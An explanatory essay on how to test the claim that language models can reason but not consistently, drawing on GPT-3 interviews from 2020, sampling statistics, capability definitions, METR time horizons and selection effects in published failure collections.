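# Testing the claim that a language model can reason, but not consistently

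## What the claim says and why a mixed record fits it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing until it predicts well what comes next, and it answers questions by continuing the prompt, which is the text a user types. People have argued about whether such programs reason roughly since the programs began giving passable answers. One view that is now common is that a language model can reason, but not consistently.

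An early case is *To what extent is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* (Turner, 2020), a thread on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Soon after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, Alex Turner posted a series of "interviews" with it there. Turner used the model through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, and set up several of the interviews as conversations with the physicist Stephen Hawking, so that the model would write Hawking's lines.

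The first interview concerned a bullet fired straight up, with no air resistance. The reply was that the bullet never comes back without gravity and falls to the ground with it. Turner then made up a case that probably appears in few textbooks, in which gravity acts for three seconds after the shot and then stops forever. The reply was that the bullet would rise forever, which is correct. The reply was the same when gravity lasted five minutes, but this time it was wrong. Gravity slows the bullet by 9.8 metres per second every second, so the bullet is still rising after t seconds only if it started faster than 9.8 × t. Three seconds of gravity slows it by about 29 metres per second, a small fraction of a bullet's speed. To still be rising after five minutes, it would have to start faster than 2,940 metres per second, and even a tank gun fires at only about 1,700.

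Turner called the answer incorrect and asked again, and the output changed to the right answer. When Turner asked how long gravity would have to last for the bullet to fall back, GPT-3 produced "about two minutes". This is a strikingly good estimate, because two minutes of gravity would slow a bullet by 1,176 metres per second, and the fastest modern rifles fire at a little over 1,200. But a few lines later, the output has the bullet falling back after two minutes and one second of gravity and escaping after three minutes, which cannot both be true of any bullet.

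AI Dungeon also let players discard a reply and generate another from the same text, which they called rerolling. Turner noted the rerolls, which show that some successes came only after failed attempts. A question about lighting a fire in a forest got a sensible answer on the third attempt, after a reply about a lack of oxygen. A puzzle about a man pretending to read a French book got decent replies about 30% of the time. Many attempts at a sum about birthday cakes all failed; the answer is 49, and one reply was 586. Another participant tried the bullet questions and mostly got replies in which the bullet rose forever, even in the five-minute case. This participant suspected that Turner had been lucky, but still thought GPT-3 could reason at some level. Turner went back to the same set-up and found "Hawking" much duller than before.

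One commenter wrote that the examples made it undeniable that GPT-3 could reason to an extent, but that it "can't seem to do it consistently", perhaps like a person with spells of clarity and confusion. Many people have since drawn the same conclusion.

### Why two runs of one prompt differ

Rerolling works because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. GPT-3 has about 50,000 tokens to choose from. A separate procedure, called sampling, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. Sampling doesn't revise earlier tokens, so one unlucky draw early on can make the rest of an answer go wrong.

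A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature T, the procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In an invented example, only three words can follow "The bullet": "keeps" with probability 0.6, "falls" with 0.3 and "hits" with 0.1. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so the procedure squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 2, the original probabilities flatten to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely word approaches 1.

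A run is one attempt at a prompt, with no memory of earlier attempts. At temperature 1, two runs of the same model on this prompt produce the same first word with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Their first words differ more often than not, and one run may go on to describe a bullet that escapes while the other describes a bullet that returns.

Some variation remains in a model's output even at temperature 0, which should in theory remove it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This happened because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different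 order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When the company's engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts came out identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that, in models that write out long working before they answer, tiny differences in early tokens can lead to different lines of working and change the accuracy.

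### Reasoning, matching and luck

A right answer may not be evidence of reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2023), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that reasoning often takes several steps of inference and requires abstraction, meaning that the ability is not tied to the example at hand. Someone who can reason about addition can do 23 + 37 and also any other sum. The rival explanation for a right answer is that the model finds patterns in its training text that resemble the prompt and answers from those. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) similarly describes the rival as retrieval by surface features instead of flexible adaptation.

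For the purpose of a test, reasoning is reaching an answer by steps that would carry over to a changed problem of the same structure. Matching is producing an answer because it resembles familiar text, without such steps. In the bullet problem, a solver that compares the starting speed with 9.8 × t can handle any duration. A solver that has only learned to associate "no gravity" with things floating away will be right about three seconds and wrong about five minutes. GPT-3's first two replies fit this second pattern, but two replies are far too few to show that it was matching.

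A lucky answer is a correct answer produced without the reasoning the tester wanted to examine. Turner's bullet questions make lucky answers likely because the bullet either returns or does not, so a random guess would be right half the time. After Turner called one reply incorrect, only one other answer was possible.

Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between reasoning and matching, and about whether there is one. General definitions do little to settle this. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), for example, starts by defining reasoning as drawing conclusions and making decisions from available knowledge, which a good lookup table might satisfy. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) says that telling matching from genuine reasoning "remains a challenge" and looks at behaviour instead, since a solver that understands the concepts should still be able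 to solve a problem when its surface features change. Mitchell cites work by Wu and colleagues that places the two on a continuum, with some of a model's skill transferring to unfamiliar versions of a task and some not.

A participant in the 2020 thread went further, arguing that very good matching and reasoning are the same thing, or not different enough to matter in a discussion of AI. On this view, the contrast comes from human experience. People match quickly and without noticing in fields they know well, and reason slowly and deliberately where they lack practice, but a program built very differently need not divide its work this way. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) makes the related but more careful point that if patterns of any degree of abstraction count, almost everything a model does is pattern matching, so the useful question is which kinds of pattern it has learned.

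There is also evidence that people would fail the usual test for real reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday stories with a gap and two ways to fill it. People chose correctly 71% of the time, and people and models tended to make mistakes in the same places, often because of details that should make no difference. In one story, coffee stands on the table and somebody turns on the stove, and 79% of people recognised that the coffee gets colder. When the story had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% recognised that the stew gets colder. The researchers also found some components inside the models that respond to a story's abstract structure and others that respond to its particular content. Switching off the content components reduced the models' resemblance to people more than switching off the structural ones.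 They conclude that anyone who takes such errors as proof that models do not really reason must say the same of people.

The stew result is somewhat suspect. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score below 1% suggests that people read the story differently, since somebody who turns on a stove near a stew presumably means to heat it. The larger argument still holds, but it concerns who can be said to reason. The working definition remains usable because a tester can still count how often a person's or program's correct answer stays correct when the content changes.

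### How both sides absorb the same record

The problem with the claim that a language model can reason, but not consistently, is that it fits any answer the model gives. A right answer counts as evidence that the model can reason, and a wrong one as evidence that it does so inconsistently. The claim specifies neither a set of problems nor a success rate, which is the share of runs that end in a correct answer. It would therefore fit a model that got nine, five or only one out of ten right.

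Even if a model failed every run, or passed every run, the claim would not be refuted. If a model's true success rate on some question is 1%, ten runs will all fail with probability 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%, so a defender can always say that the model has the ability but hasn't shown it yet. Likewise, a model that is right 99% of the time will get ten out of ten about 90% of the time, so a perfect score doesn't rule out inconsistency. A maxim quoted in the thread made the first defence into a rule: sampling can prove that a model has some knowledge but never that it lacks it. The maxim is partly right, since a badly written prompt can hide an ability, but anyone who applies it without limiting the number of attempts can never conclude that an ability is missing.

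Some participants in the thread treated failures as support for the claim. One asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each, and Hawking answered eight. The program then wrote the questioner's next line, which corrected Hawking and gave the right number. The participant took this as a sign that GPT-3 knew more than it had shown. Another participant tried a small logic puzzle with made-up words, admired the first reply, then rerolled several times and got nonsense. This participant concluded that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic but took its task to be imitating a dull human.

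Defenders took the mixed record as evidence of an unreliable ability to reason, but sceptics could take it as evidence of no ability. One sceptic argued that a real reasoning process would not swing between good argument and gibberish. Defenders replied that random sampling would produce such swings whatever the model had computed.

In August 2020, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had 157 tests of everyday reasoning run on GPT-3. Their *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists the results for 83 examples, nine run only at temperature 0 and the rest at both 0 and 0.7. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) later reported 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed responses. The title of their magazine article on the tests said that the program "has no idea what it's talking about". To their credit,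 they published every result, including the successes. But a 45% success rate doesn't justify that title or Turner's more hopeful reading. With only one or two runs per example, the results also can't distinguish questions GPT-3 nearly always got right from those it got right about half the time.

Some still deny that language models reason. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) compares a model to a student who has seen many worked solutions and fits new problems to them. On this view, occasional success beyond the human level is often a sign of "overfitting to common patterns", while errors that a person with basic training would avoid are evidence that the model isn't reasoning. This account may be correct, but as stated it can explain any right or wrong answer, as can the claim that models can reason, but not consistently.

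The participant who doubted the distinction between matching and reasoning had earlier been on the sceptical side, and described how that position kept itself alive. Each time GPT-3 managed a task that seemed to need reasoning, the automatic response was that this was not real reasoning and that matching could have done it. Then came a more impressive success, and the same response. Without a clear idea of what reasoning was, the participant realised, "I could keep raising the bar in my head." The remedy on offer was an exercise for sceptics: name the simplest problem that would tell the two apart, and commit to a change of mind if GPT-3 solves it. (The same participant pointed out that "capable" has at least three senses, which lets the bar move in the other direction as well.)

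The sceptic first answered the challenge with the Turing test, in which competent judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from a person. The challenger objected that this was still vague. The sceptic hadn't said who counts as competent or what the judges would ask, so if a program passed, a sceptic could still complain that they had asked the wrong things. The sceptic defended some vagueness because people recognised fire long before chemistry could define it, and because chess had once looked like a definitive test of intelligence until a program won at it and people changed their minds. Pressed further, the sceptic named tasks that a program could plainly fail, such as playing the video game Snake perfectly on maps it had never seen. But these were tasks for a game-playing system and would have settled little about GPT-3.

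By late 2026 the gap between models' best and worst results had grown wide. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) points to gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, and to formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet models still sometimes missed elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models in the exam were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeats and close variants. The argument is now mostly about how dependable the models are, and the old ambiguity remains because the same model can pass or fail a question depending on its wording. On a standard set of school arithmetic problems, *Revealing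 what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that the median model could solve 64% of the problems it had failed when they were reworded in at least one other way.

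## Writing the claim so that it can be wrong

A tester first has to decide what "can" means in the claim that a language model can reason, but not consistently. The participant in the 2020 thread who challenged sceptics to name a decisive problem also imagined a box that produces gibberish half the time and well-formed, original arguments the other half. Is the box capable of reasoning? What if only a tenth of its output is good? The participant thought the answer depended on which of three senses of "capable" was meant.

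### Three senses of "capable"

A model is capable of reasoning in the literal sense if it has done so once. It is capable in the probabilistic sense if it gives correct lines of reasoning more weight than incorrect ones across many subjects. There are so many possible texts that this would be very hard to do without something like reasoning. It is capable in the practical sense if people can depend on it. The participant's example was a driverless car that picks its steering and braking at random from a list of likely actions. Many of the picks may be good, but nobody would call the car capable of driving if it sometimes crashes.

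The table shows how the three senses apply to invented models with success rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.95 on the same problems. Here, "dependable" means right at least 90% of the time.

| Success rate | Literal | Probabilistic | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes, after enough runs | Usually no | No |
| 0.6 | Yes | Yes, if the rate holds across subjects | No |
| 0.95 | Yes | Yes, if the rate holds across subjects | Yes |

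The literal sense mostly measures the tester's patience. A model with a success rate of 0.1 will be right at least once in ten runs with probability 65%, and at least once in 44 runs with probability 99%. (Researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of runs.)

The probabilistic sense of the claim depends on which other answers the model might give. Another commenter imagined a model that explains gravity by general relativity with probability 0.1 and by Newton's theory with probability 0.9. That model has narrowed all possible texts to two serious candidates, and a little more evidence could make it favour the better one. If it instead gives general relativity 0.1, Newton's theory 0.2 and something completely irrelevant 0.7, it is unclear whether it understands gravity, and the commenter thought that the ordinary idea of knowing something no longer works. A success rate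 of 0.6 is ambiguous too, because a model could reach it by always being right about arithmetic and being right about physics only a fifth of the time.

For the practical sense, how the model will be used matters as much as its success rate. If a job needs twenty correct answers in a row, a model with a rate of 0.95 will finish it only 36% of the time. Someone who can easily check answers may be content with a rate of 0.1, since one run in ten will, on average, give a correct answer.

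The participant judged GPT-3 capable in the literal and probabilistic senses. They said it was "definitely" not capable in the practical sense, but a few paragraphs later they said it "kind of" was. Without a numerical threshold, even the person who had drawn these distinctions changed their standard.

The popular claim also shifts from a literal sense to a practical one. People usually mean "can reason" literally, since they support it with a few impressive answers, but they mean "not consistently" practically. As a result, the claim fits many different success rates.

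### Why the number of attempts needs a limit

A writer who had spent weeks getting GPT-3 to produce poems and stories came up with the maxim that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. The writer had often seen failures reported by other people disappear with a better prompt. A run can fail because the prompt is unclear, it contains too few examples or the sampling settings are poor, and none of these shows what the model has learned. On this argument, what matters is "whether any prompt works", because a model is unlikely to succeed by accident, just as a person can easily fail an IQ test on purpose but is unlikely to ace one by accident.

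There is good evidence that a low score can understate what a model has learned. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 at first scored below chance, but later scored above 70% with better prompts. Its arithmetic improved a great deal when people wrote long numbers with commas. More recently, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) raised a model's score without training it or rewording the questions. They compared the internal activity of a larger model when it was and was not prompted to work step by step, and added a version of the difference to the activity of a smaller model, Qwen1.5-7B. The smaller model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 8.0% to 20.1%, so the original score was not the limit of what it had learned.

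No record of a model's successes and failures can refute the popular claim, because the claim is only that at least one success and at least one failure exist. One success proves that some prompt works, for example, and no finite number of failures can refute it. By contrast, a single failure would refute the claim that the model never fails, though no finite number of successes could prove it.

A claim becomes testable when it limits the prompts and runs. Suppose a defender says that at least one of ten listed prompts will get the model to answer half the problems correctly, with 20 runs for each prompt. If all ten fall short, the defender was wrong. Similarly, "it never fails" can be rewritten as "it will make at most two mistakes in 200 runs". A third mistake would refute that claim, and completing all 200 runs with two or fewer would confirm it.

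The result covers only the prompts on the list. Even if all 200 runs fail, the model's average success rate with those prompts could still be as high as about 1.5%. By the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 3/n after n failures and no successes. A defender may also propose an eleventh prompt, provided that it doesn't supply part of the reasoning, but this is a new claim that needs its own test.

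### The argument that some failures are decisive

*GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) argued almost the reverse of the claim. Arkoudas tested OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable language model, on 21 simple reasoning problems, and it solved none of them. He had made up most of the problems and altered the rest so that GPT-4 would be less likely to recognise them. He concluded that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning", despite occasional flashes of brilliance.

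The argument starts from the view that reasoning means justifying conclusions as well as reaching them. A right answer reached by bad reasoning doesn't count, so the tester has to read the model's explanation and see how the model responds when someone points out an error. Arkoudas found the explanations worse than the answers. They showed a poor grasp of ideas that all other reasoning depends on, such as what it means for a conclusion to follow from premises or for something to belong to a set. A model that lacks these ideas cannot have reasoned through a harder problem, so a brilliant answer to one probably came from elsewhere, such as memory.

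One objection is that people make mistakes too, and nobody concludes that people can't reason. Arkoudas replied that untrained people often do reason badly, much as most people sing badly, and that reasoning well takes training. Arkoudas also argued that trained people make a different kind of mistake, as when a tired logician slips but promptly corrects the error. If a person made GPT-4's mistakes and kept making them under repeated questioning, Arkoudas would conclude "without any hesitation" that the person could not reason, however many impeccable arguments they had produced elsewhere.

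The two sides disagree about which results reflect the model's ability to reason. Under the maxim, a failure may be due to the prompt, but a success has to come from something in the model. Arkoudas argues that the model may have memorized a correct answer, and that only a missing concept can explain persistent failure on an elementary problem. This seriously challenges anyone who points to a few impressive answers, because it explains both the successes and the failures without assuming that the model reasons.

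The weak point of Arkoudas's argument is its assumption that a language model, like a person, must be able to solve easy problems before it can solve hard ones. A person who can't tell whether one statement follows from another will not win a programming contest. But by 2026, some models performed at gold-medal level on new contest problems and still missed elementary questions. Memorisation is a poor explanation for solving new problems. Arkoudas's position is also hard to refute in one respect, since further successes would only raise the suspicion of memorisation.

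In other respects the judgement is more testable than most. It names one model and describes a class of simple problems. Anyone can give the same 21 problems to another model. Arkoudas limited the judgement to GPT-4 "at present" and did not think anyone could rule out in advance a system that reasons as well as an average engineer. It therefore applies to a model released in March 2023 and is little evidence about the models of 2026.

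### Success when the model "tries"

Both sides need a way to tell which successes and failures count as evidence. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt one from a philosophical debate about human abilities. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried".

One success is not enough to show that a model has an ability. A program that ignores the prompt and picks every token at random has some chance of producing any text, including a proof or a sonnet, so in the literal sense it could do everything. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, its chance of producing one particular five-token answer is about 1 in 3 × 10²³, and hardly anyone would say that it has the ability to do these things.

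Reliability is not enough to show an ability either. Harding and Sharadin describe a man called Kevin who correctly sorts Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin has memorised the labels of these particular vases, or if the forgeries happen to be shabbier and he is sorting by condition, his perfect score does not show that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without adding the numbers.

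This is why they bring in the idea of trying. A model "tries" to add when addition is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that the model wants anything. They propose a behavioural test with two conditions. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34". The model that was told to output 57 fails the test because it still outputs 57 when 23 becomes 24. The output does not have to be correct, so a model can try to add and get the wrong answer.

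The tester writes many questions and runs them on the model under several sets of conditions, which include the prompt and the sampling settings. The tester then discards every output that fails a test, fixed in advance, of whether the model was trying to answer. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions.

This gives "can reason, but not consistently" a more exact meaning. Suppose a model is given 100 questions, tries to solve 60 and gets 57 of those right, while its other 40 outputs are wrong. Its overall success rate is 57%, but its success rate when it tries is 95%. One could fairly say that this model has the ability and often fails to use it. If it had tried only five questions and got them all right, that conclusion would have much less support, because a model with a true success rate of 55% would also get all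 five right about one time in twenty. Harding and Sharadin therefore warn against relying on results from a narrow range of attempts.

The account leaves the tester to decide what counts as doing the task, which conditions to try, which changes matter and how often the model must succeed to do it "reliably". Harding and Sharadin expect the required rate to vary with the ability, since a single success may be worrying if the task is harmful. They also admit that the behavioural test can't separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs, and that for some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may matter. Another difficult case is a model trained so thoroughly that it never tries to write hate speech. It might succeed if it tried, but it seems natural to say that it can no longer do it.

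The test can also mislead when outputs vary by chance. Suppose a model adds correctly 60% of the time and makes scattered errors otherwise. If the tester rewords a question that the model got wrong, the new answer will probably be different, so the test will classify the original error as a failure to try and discard it. Correct answers will pass more often because they recur. The test therefore removes mistakes and makes the model look more reliable than it is. A tester can avoid this by running each wording many times and comparing how often each answer appears.

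### Minimum success rates

Another approach is to put a number in the definition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as capable of solving a problem if its success rate is at least 0.125, which is one correct answer in eight runs on average. This threshold is meant to separate a stable ability from lucky guesses. The paper counts a model as incapable if its success rate is below about 0.023. That figure is 3 divided by 128, from applying the rule of three to a model that has failed 128 runs in a row. Problems with success rates in between are called "transitional".

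Meeting the threshold is evidence of capability only when lucky guesses are rare. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, twice the required rate of 12.5%. Wang and colleagues used made-up algebraic systems in which the model has to write out the result, so guessing would seldom work. Even on these problems, a capable model may be unreliable, since one with a 12.5% success rate fails all eight runs about a third of the time.

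In Wang and colleagues' main example, a problem has five steps, and a model gets each one right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The model counts as capable of every step, but it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.002, so it counts as incapable of the problem. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the success rate for the problem becomes 0.168 and the model counts as capable. They call this a new capability, but someone else could say that the model always had the ability and has become more consistent. Both descriptions fit the same numbers, so the dispute can continue until someone specifies whether the claim is about steps or whole problems.

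Balasubramanian and colleagues define a model as having a capability if its average performance, over stated ranges of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under minor rewording. They call a capability latent if prompting or a change to the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to gain it.

Averaging over prompts can give the opposite verdict from taking the best one. Suppose five prompts give success rates of 0.95, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.15. Under Harding and Sharadin's account, the model would probably count as having the ability because one prompt gives 0.95, provided that the outputs pass the test for trying. But the average is 0.4, which would fall below a baseline of 0.5. A company that controls the prompt may reasonably care about the best result, whereas the average is a better guide to what ordinary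 users will get. The tester has to choose between the two measures before seeing the scores.

### A measure with the success rate built in

The best-known measure of AI capability that includes a success rate is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long a task could be before a model's success rate fell to 50%. A time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

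Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define it for any success rate. Let p(t) be the probability that a model solves a task that takes people time t. The time horizon at success rate q is the value of t for which p(t) = q. METR's original method estimates p(t) with a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each time the task doubles in length, it falls by β.

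The time horizon depends heavily on the choice of q. In *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, tdo (2025) relayed METR's figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, but only 25 minutes at 80%. Fitting the curve to these two points gives a β of about 0.56. Extending the curve gives a horizon of roughly four minutes at 95% and 30 seconds at 99%. A person could therefore say that GPT-5 handled two-hour tasks or half-minute tasks, depending on the q they chose.

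The last two figures are calculated rather than measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Even the 80% figure depends on the shape of the curve. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%.

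A 50% success rate also leaves open whether a model is inconsistent. The model could succeed half the time on every task, or always succeed on half of the tasks and never on the others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of the tasks would have had six identical results, instead of about two-thirds. GPT-5 was thus "capable, but not consistent" on about a third of these tasks, and applying the phrase to all of them would obscure its consistent success or failure on the rest.

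A claim about "language models" that gives neither a model nor a date will soon be outdated, because time horizons have grown very quickly. Using a larger task set introduced in January, METR (2026) estimated that they had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, or growing roughly seventeenfold a year. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure.

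The horizon also depends on the tasks. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the results depend on the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

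Tasks from real jobs can lead to a different verdict. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts are wrong, but both sets of figures could be right about their own tasks, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly explained, and work inside a company is often neither.

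### A template for a testable claim

A testable version of the claim needs five parts, all fixed before the first run. The table lists them for a version of the bullet problem from 2020. This version requires a number and a direction as the answer, because a question with only two possible answers is too easy to guess.

| Part | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | The exact version, the prompt, the sampling settings and any tools | One dated release of a model, at temperature 1, without tools, with a fixed instruction to show its working |
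| Population of problems | A rule that determines which problems belong, and how to draw them | An object flies straight up without air resistance, and gravity stops after a stated time, before the object lands. How fast is it moving at that moment, and in which direction? A program draws 100 problems at random, with starting speeds from 50 to 3,000 metres per second |
| Permitted changes | What may vary without changing the reasoning required | The object, the wording, the order of the sentences and the numbers, but no hints or formulas |
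| Threshold | The success rates that count as capable and as consistent, and the number of runs | Capable at 0.5 and consistent at 0.95, measured over ten runs of each problem |
| Refuting result | The scores that would make the claim false | A success rate below 0.5, a success rate of 0.95 or more, or fewer than 20 problems with both right and wrong answers |

In one of the problems, an object might start upward at 100 metres per second, with gravity stopping after 15 seconds. Gravity reduces its upward velocity by 9.8 × 15 = 147 metres per second, so when gravity stops the object is falling at 47 metres per second, about 400 metres above the ground.

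The full claim is that this model solves at least 50% but fewer than 95% of such problems, and that on at least 20 of the 100 its answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A success rate of 31% would refute "can reason", and 97% would refute "not consistently". The requirement for mixed answers excludes the pattern that METR found in GPT-5. If the model always solved 70 problems and never solved the other 30, its success rate would be 70%, but repeating a question would never change the result. The claim would then be false, and the tester would have to look for what the 30 problems have in common.

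## Choosing questions without selecting for success or failure

In the template above, a program draws the 100 problems at random, so nobody can favour hard or easy ones. Most examples in arguments about language models come from someone typing in questions until an answer is striking enough to show to other people, who then decide whether to pass it on. Both steps create a selection effect, a distortion caused by keeping or sharing examples because of how they turned out. Admirers of a model tend to select successes and critics failures, so both halves of "can reason, but not consistently" usually rest on selected evidence.

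### What a hunted failure proves

Hunting means trying questions until one produces the kind of answer the hunter wants. Suppose that a model fails each question with probability p, independently of the others. It gets N questions in a row right with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.001 and people ask 5,000 questions, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 0.993. If p is 0.3, the chance is practically 1. Somebody would therefore almost certainly find a failure to share with either model. Seeing that failure multiplies the odds that the model is the worse one by 1/0.993, or only about 1.007. If a tester instead picks one question at random and asks it once, a failure multiplies those odds by 0.3/0.001, or 300.

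N covers everyone whose failures might have reached the reader. A user may ask a single question, get an absurd answer and post it in good faith. But if thousands of other users got sensible answers and posted nothing, the reader is seeing an example selected for failure, even though nobody set out to find one.

Reporting how many questions were tried restores much of the information. The better model has a 1% chance of failing at least once in ten questions, and the worse one has a 97% chance. A report of at least one failure in ten questions would therefore multiply the odds that the model is the worse one by about 98.

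If people search for a failure and find one, they have refuted any claim that the model never makes that kind of mistake. That may be all an engineer needs to know if they have to rule out a dangerous error. But the search shows almost nothing about how often the model fails, which is what "not consistently" describes. Searching for successes has the same limits, since even a poor model will succeed if people try it often enough.

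### Running the failures again

If we check a model by rerunning the questions it failed, the result is easy to misread. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a model fails 950 of them 1% of the time and the other 50 half the time. If it attempts each question once, it will fail 9.5 of the easy questions and 25 of the hard ones on average, for a total of 34.5 failures and an overall failure rate of 3.45%.

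A critic keeps only the items that failed and reruns each once. The expected number of failures is then 9.5 × 0.01 + 25 × 0.5, or about 12.6 out of 34.5 (36.5%).

The failure rate on the kept items fell from 100% to 36.5%, although the model was the same. This is regression to the mean. Some items got into the collection partly through bad luck, which mostly doesn't recur. A reader could mistake the drop for progress, or quote 36.5% as the model's overall failure rate, which would exaggerate that rate more than tenfold.

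Running each kept item ten more times would separate the hard items from the easy ones well, because the model would fail a hard item at least twice with probability 99% and an easy one with probability 0.4%. Hunting for failures and then rerunning them is therefore a good way to find hard items, but a poor way to learn how common they are. This hunt missed half of the hard items because the model happened to get them right the first time.

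### The argument over GPT-3's failures

The 157 tests that Marcus and Davis had run on GPT-3 in August 2020 illustrate both problems. They published every result, but they had already filtered the questions. They designed the questions to be difficult, tried them in AI Dungeon and dropped, without keeping a record, any that got reasonable answers there. Some questions also appeared more than once, including one about cranberry juice that was run again because a word was missing. Marcus and Davis called the totals of successes and failures "essentially meaningless".

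AI Dungeon ran on a version of GPT-3, so the questions in the collection had generally produced a poor answer once before. GPT-3 nevertheless succeeded in 45% of the tests. The different settings may explain some of this, but regression to the mean would also produce such an improvement.

In June 2022, Scott Alexander guessed in *My Bet*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that a slightly better language model would fix most of the silly mistakes of DALL-E, a program that makes pictures from descriptions. Alexander also gave the then-current version of GPT-3 six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020. Four of the answers were correct, one was questionable and one was wrong.

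Davis and Marcus objected that this test could detect only improvement. Alexander had tested only questions that GPT-3 had failed in 2020, so none of its answers could go from right to wrong. Luck could also have produced much of the apparent progress. An unchanged GPT-3 with a 50% chance of answering each of the six questions correctly would have got at least four right about a third of the time.

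Davis and Marcus then ran the whole collection, minus some repeats, on the new version. They used one setting instead of two, which left 80 tests. They called an answer flawed if it was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

| Result | 157 tests in 2020 | 80 tests in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 71 (45%) | 40 (50%) |
| Failure | 70 (45%) | 32 (40%) |
| Flawed answer | 16 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

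They saw only a slight improvement by this strict count, although they found the new errors subtler and less bizarre. There were too few tests to establish even a slight improvement. The margin of error on the difference in success rates would be about 13 percentage points either way if the questions were independent, but many of them are similar, so the real margin is wider.

Their full rerun was fairer than Alexander's six questions, but it had a milder form of the same flaw. The collection no longer included the questions that AI Dungeon had answered well in 2020, so the rerun could not detect whether any of them were now answered badly.

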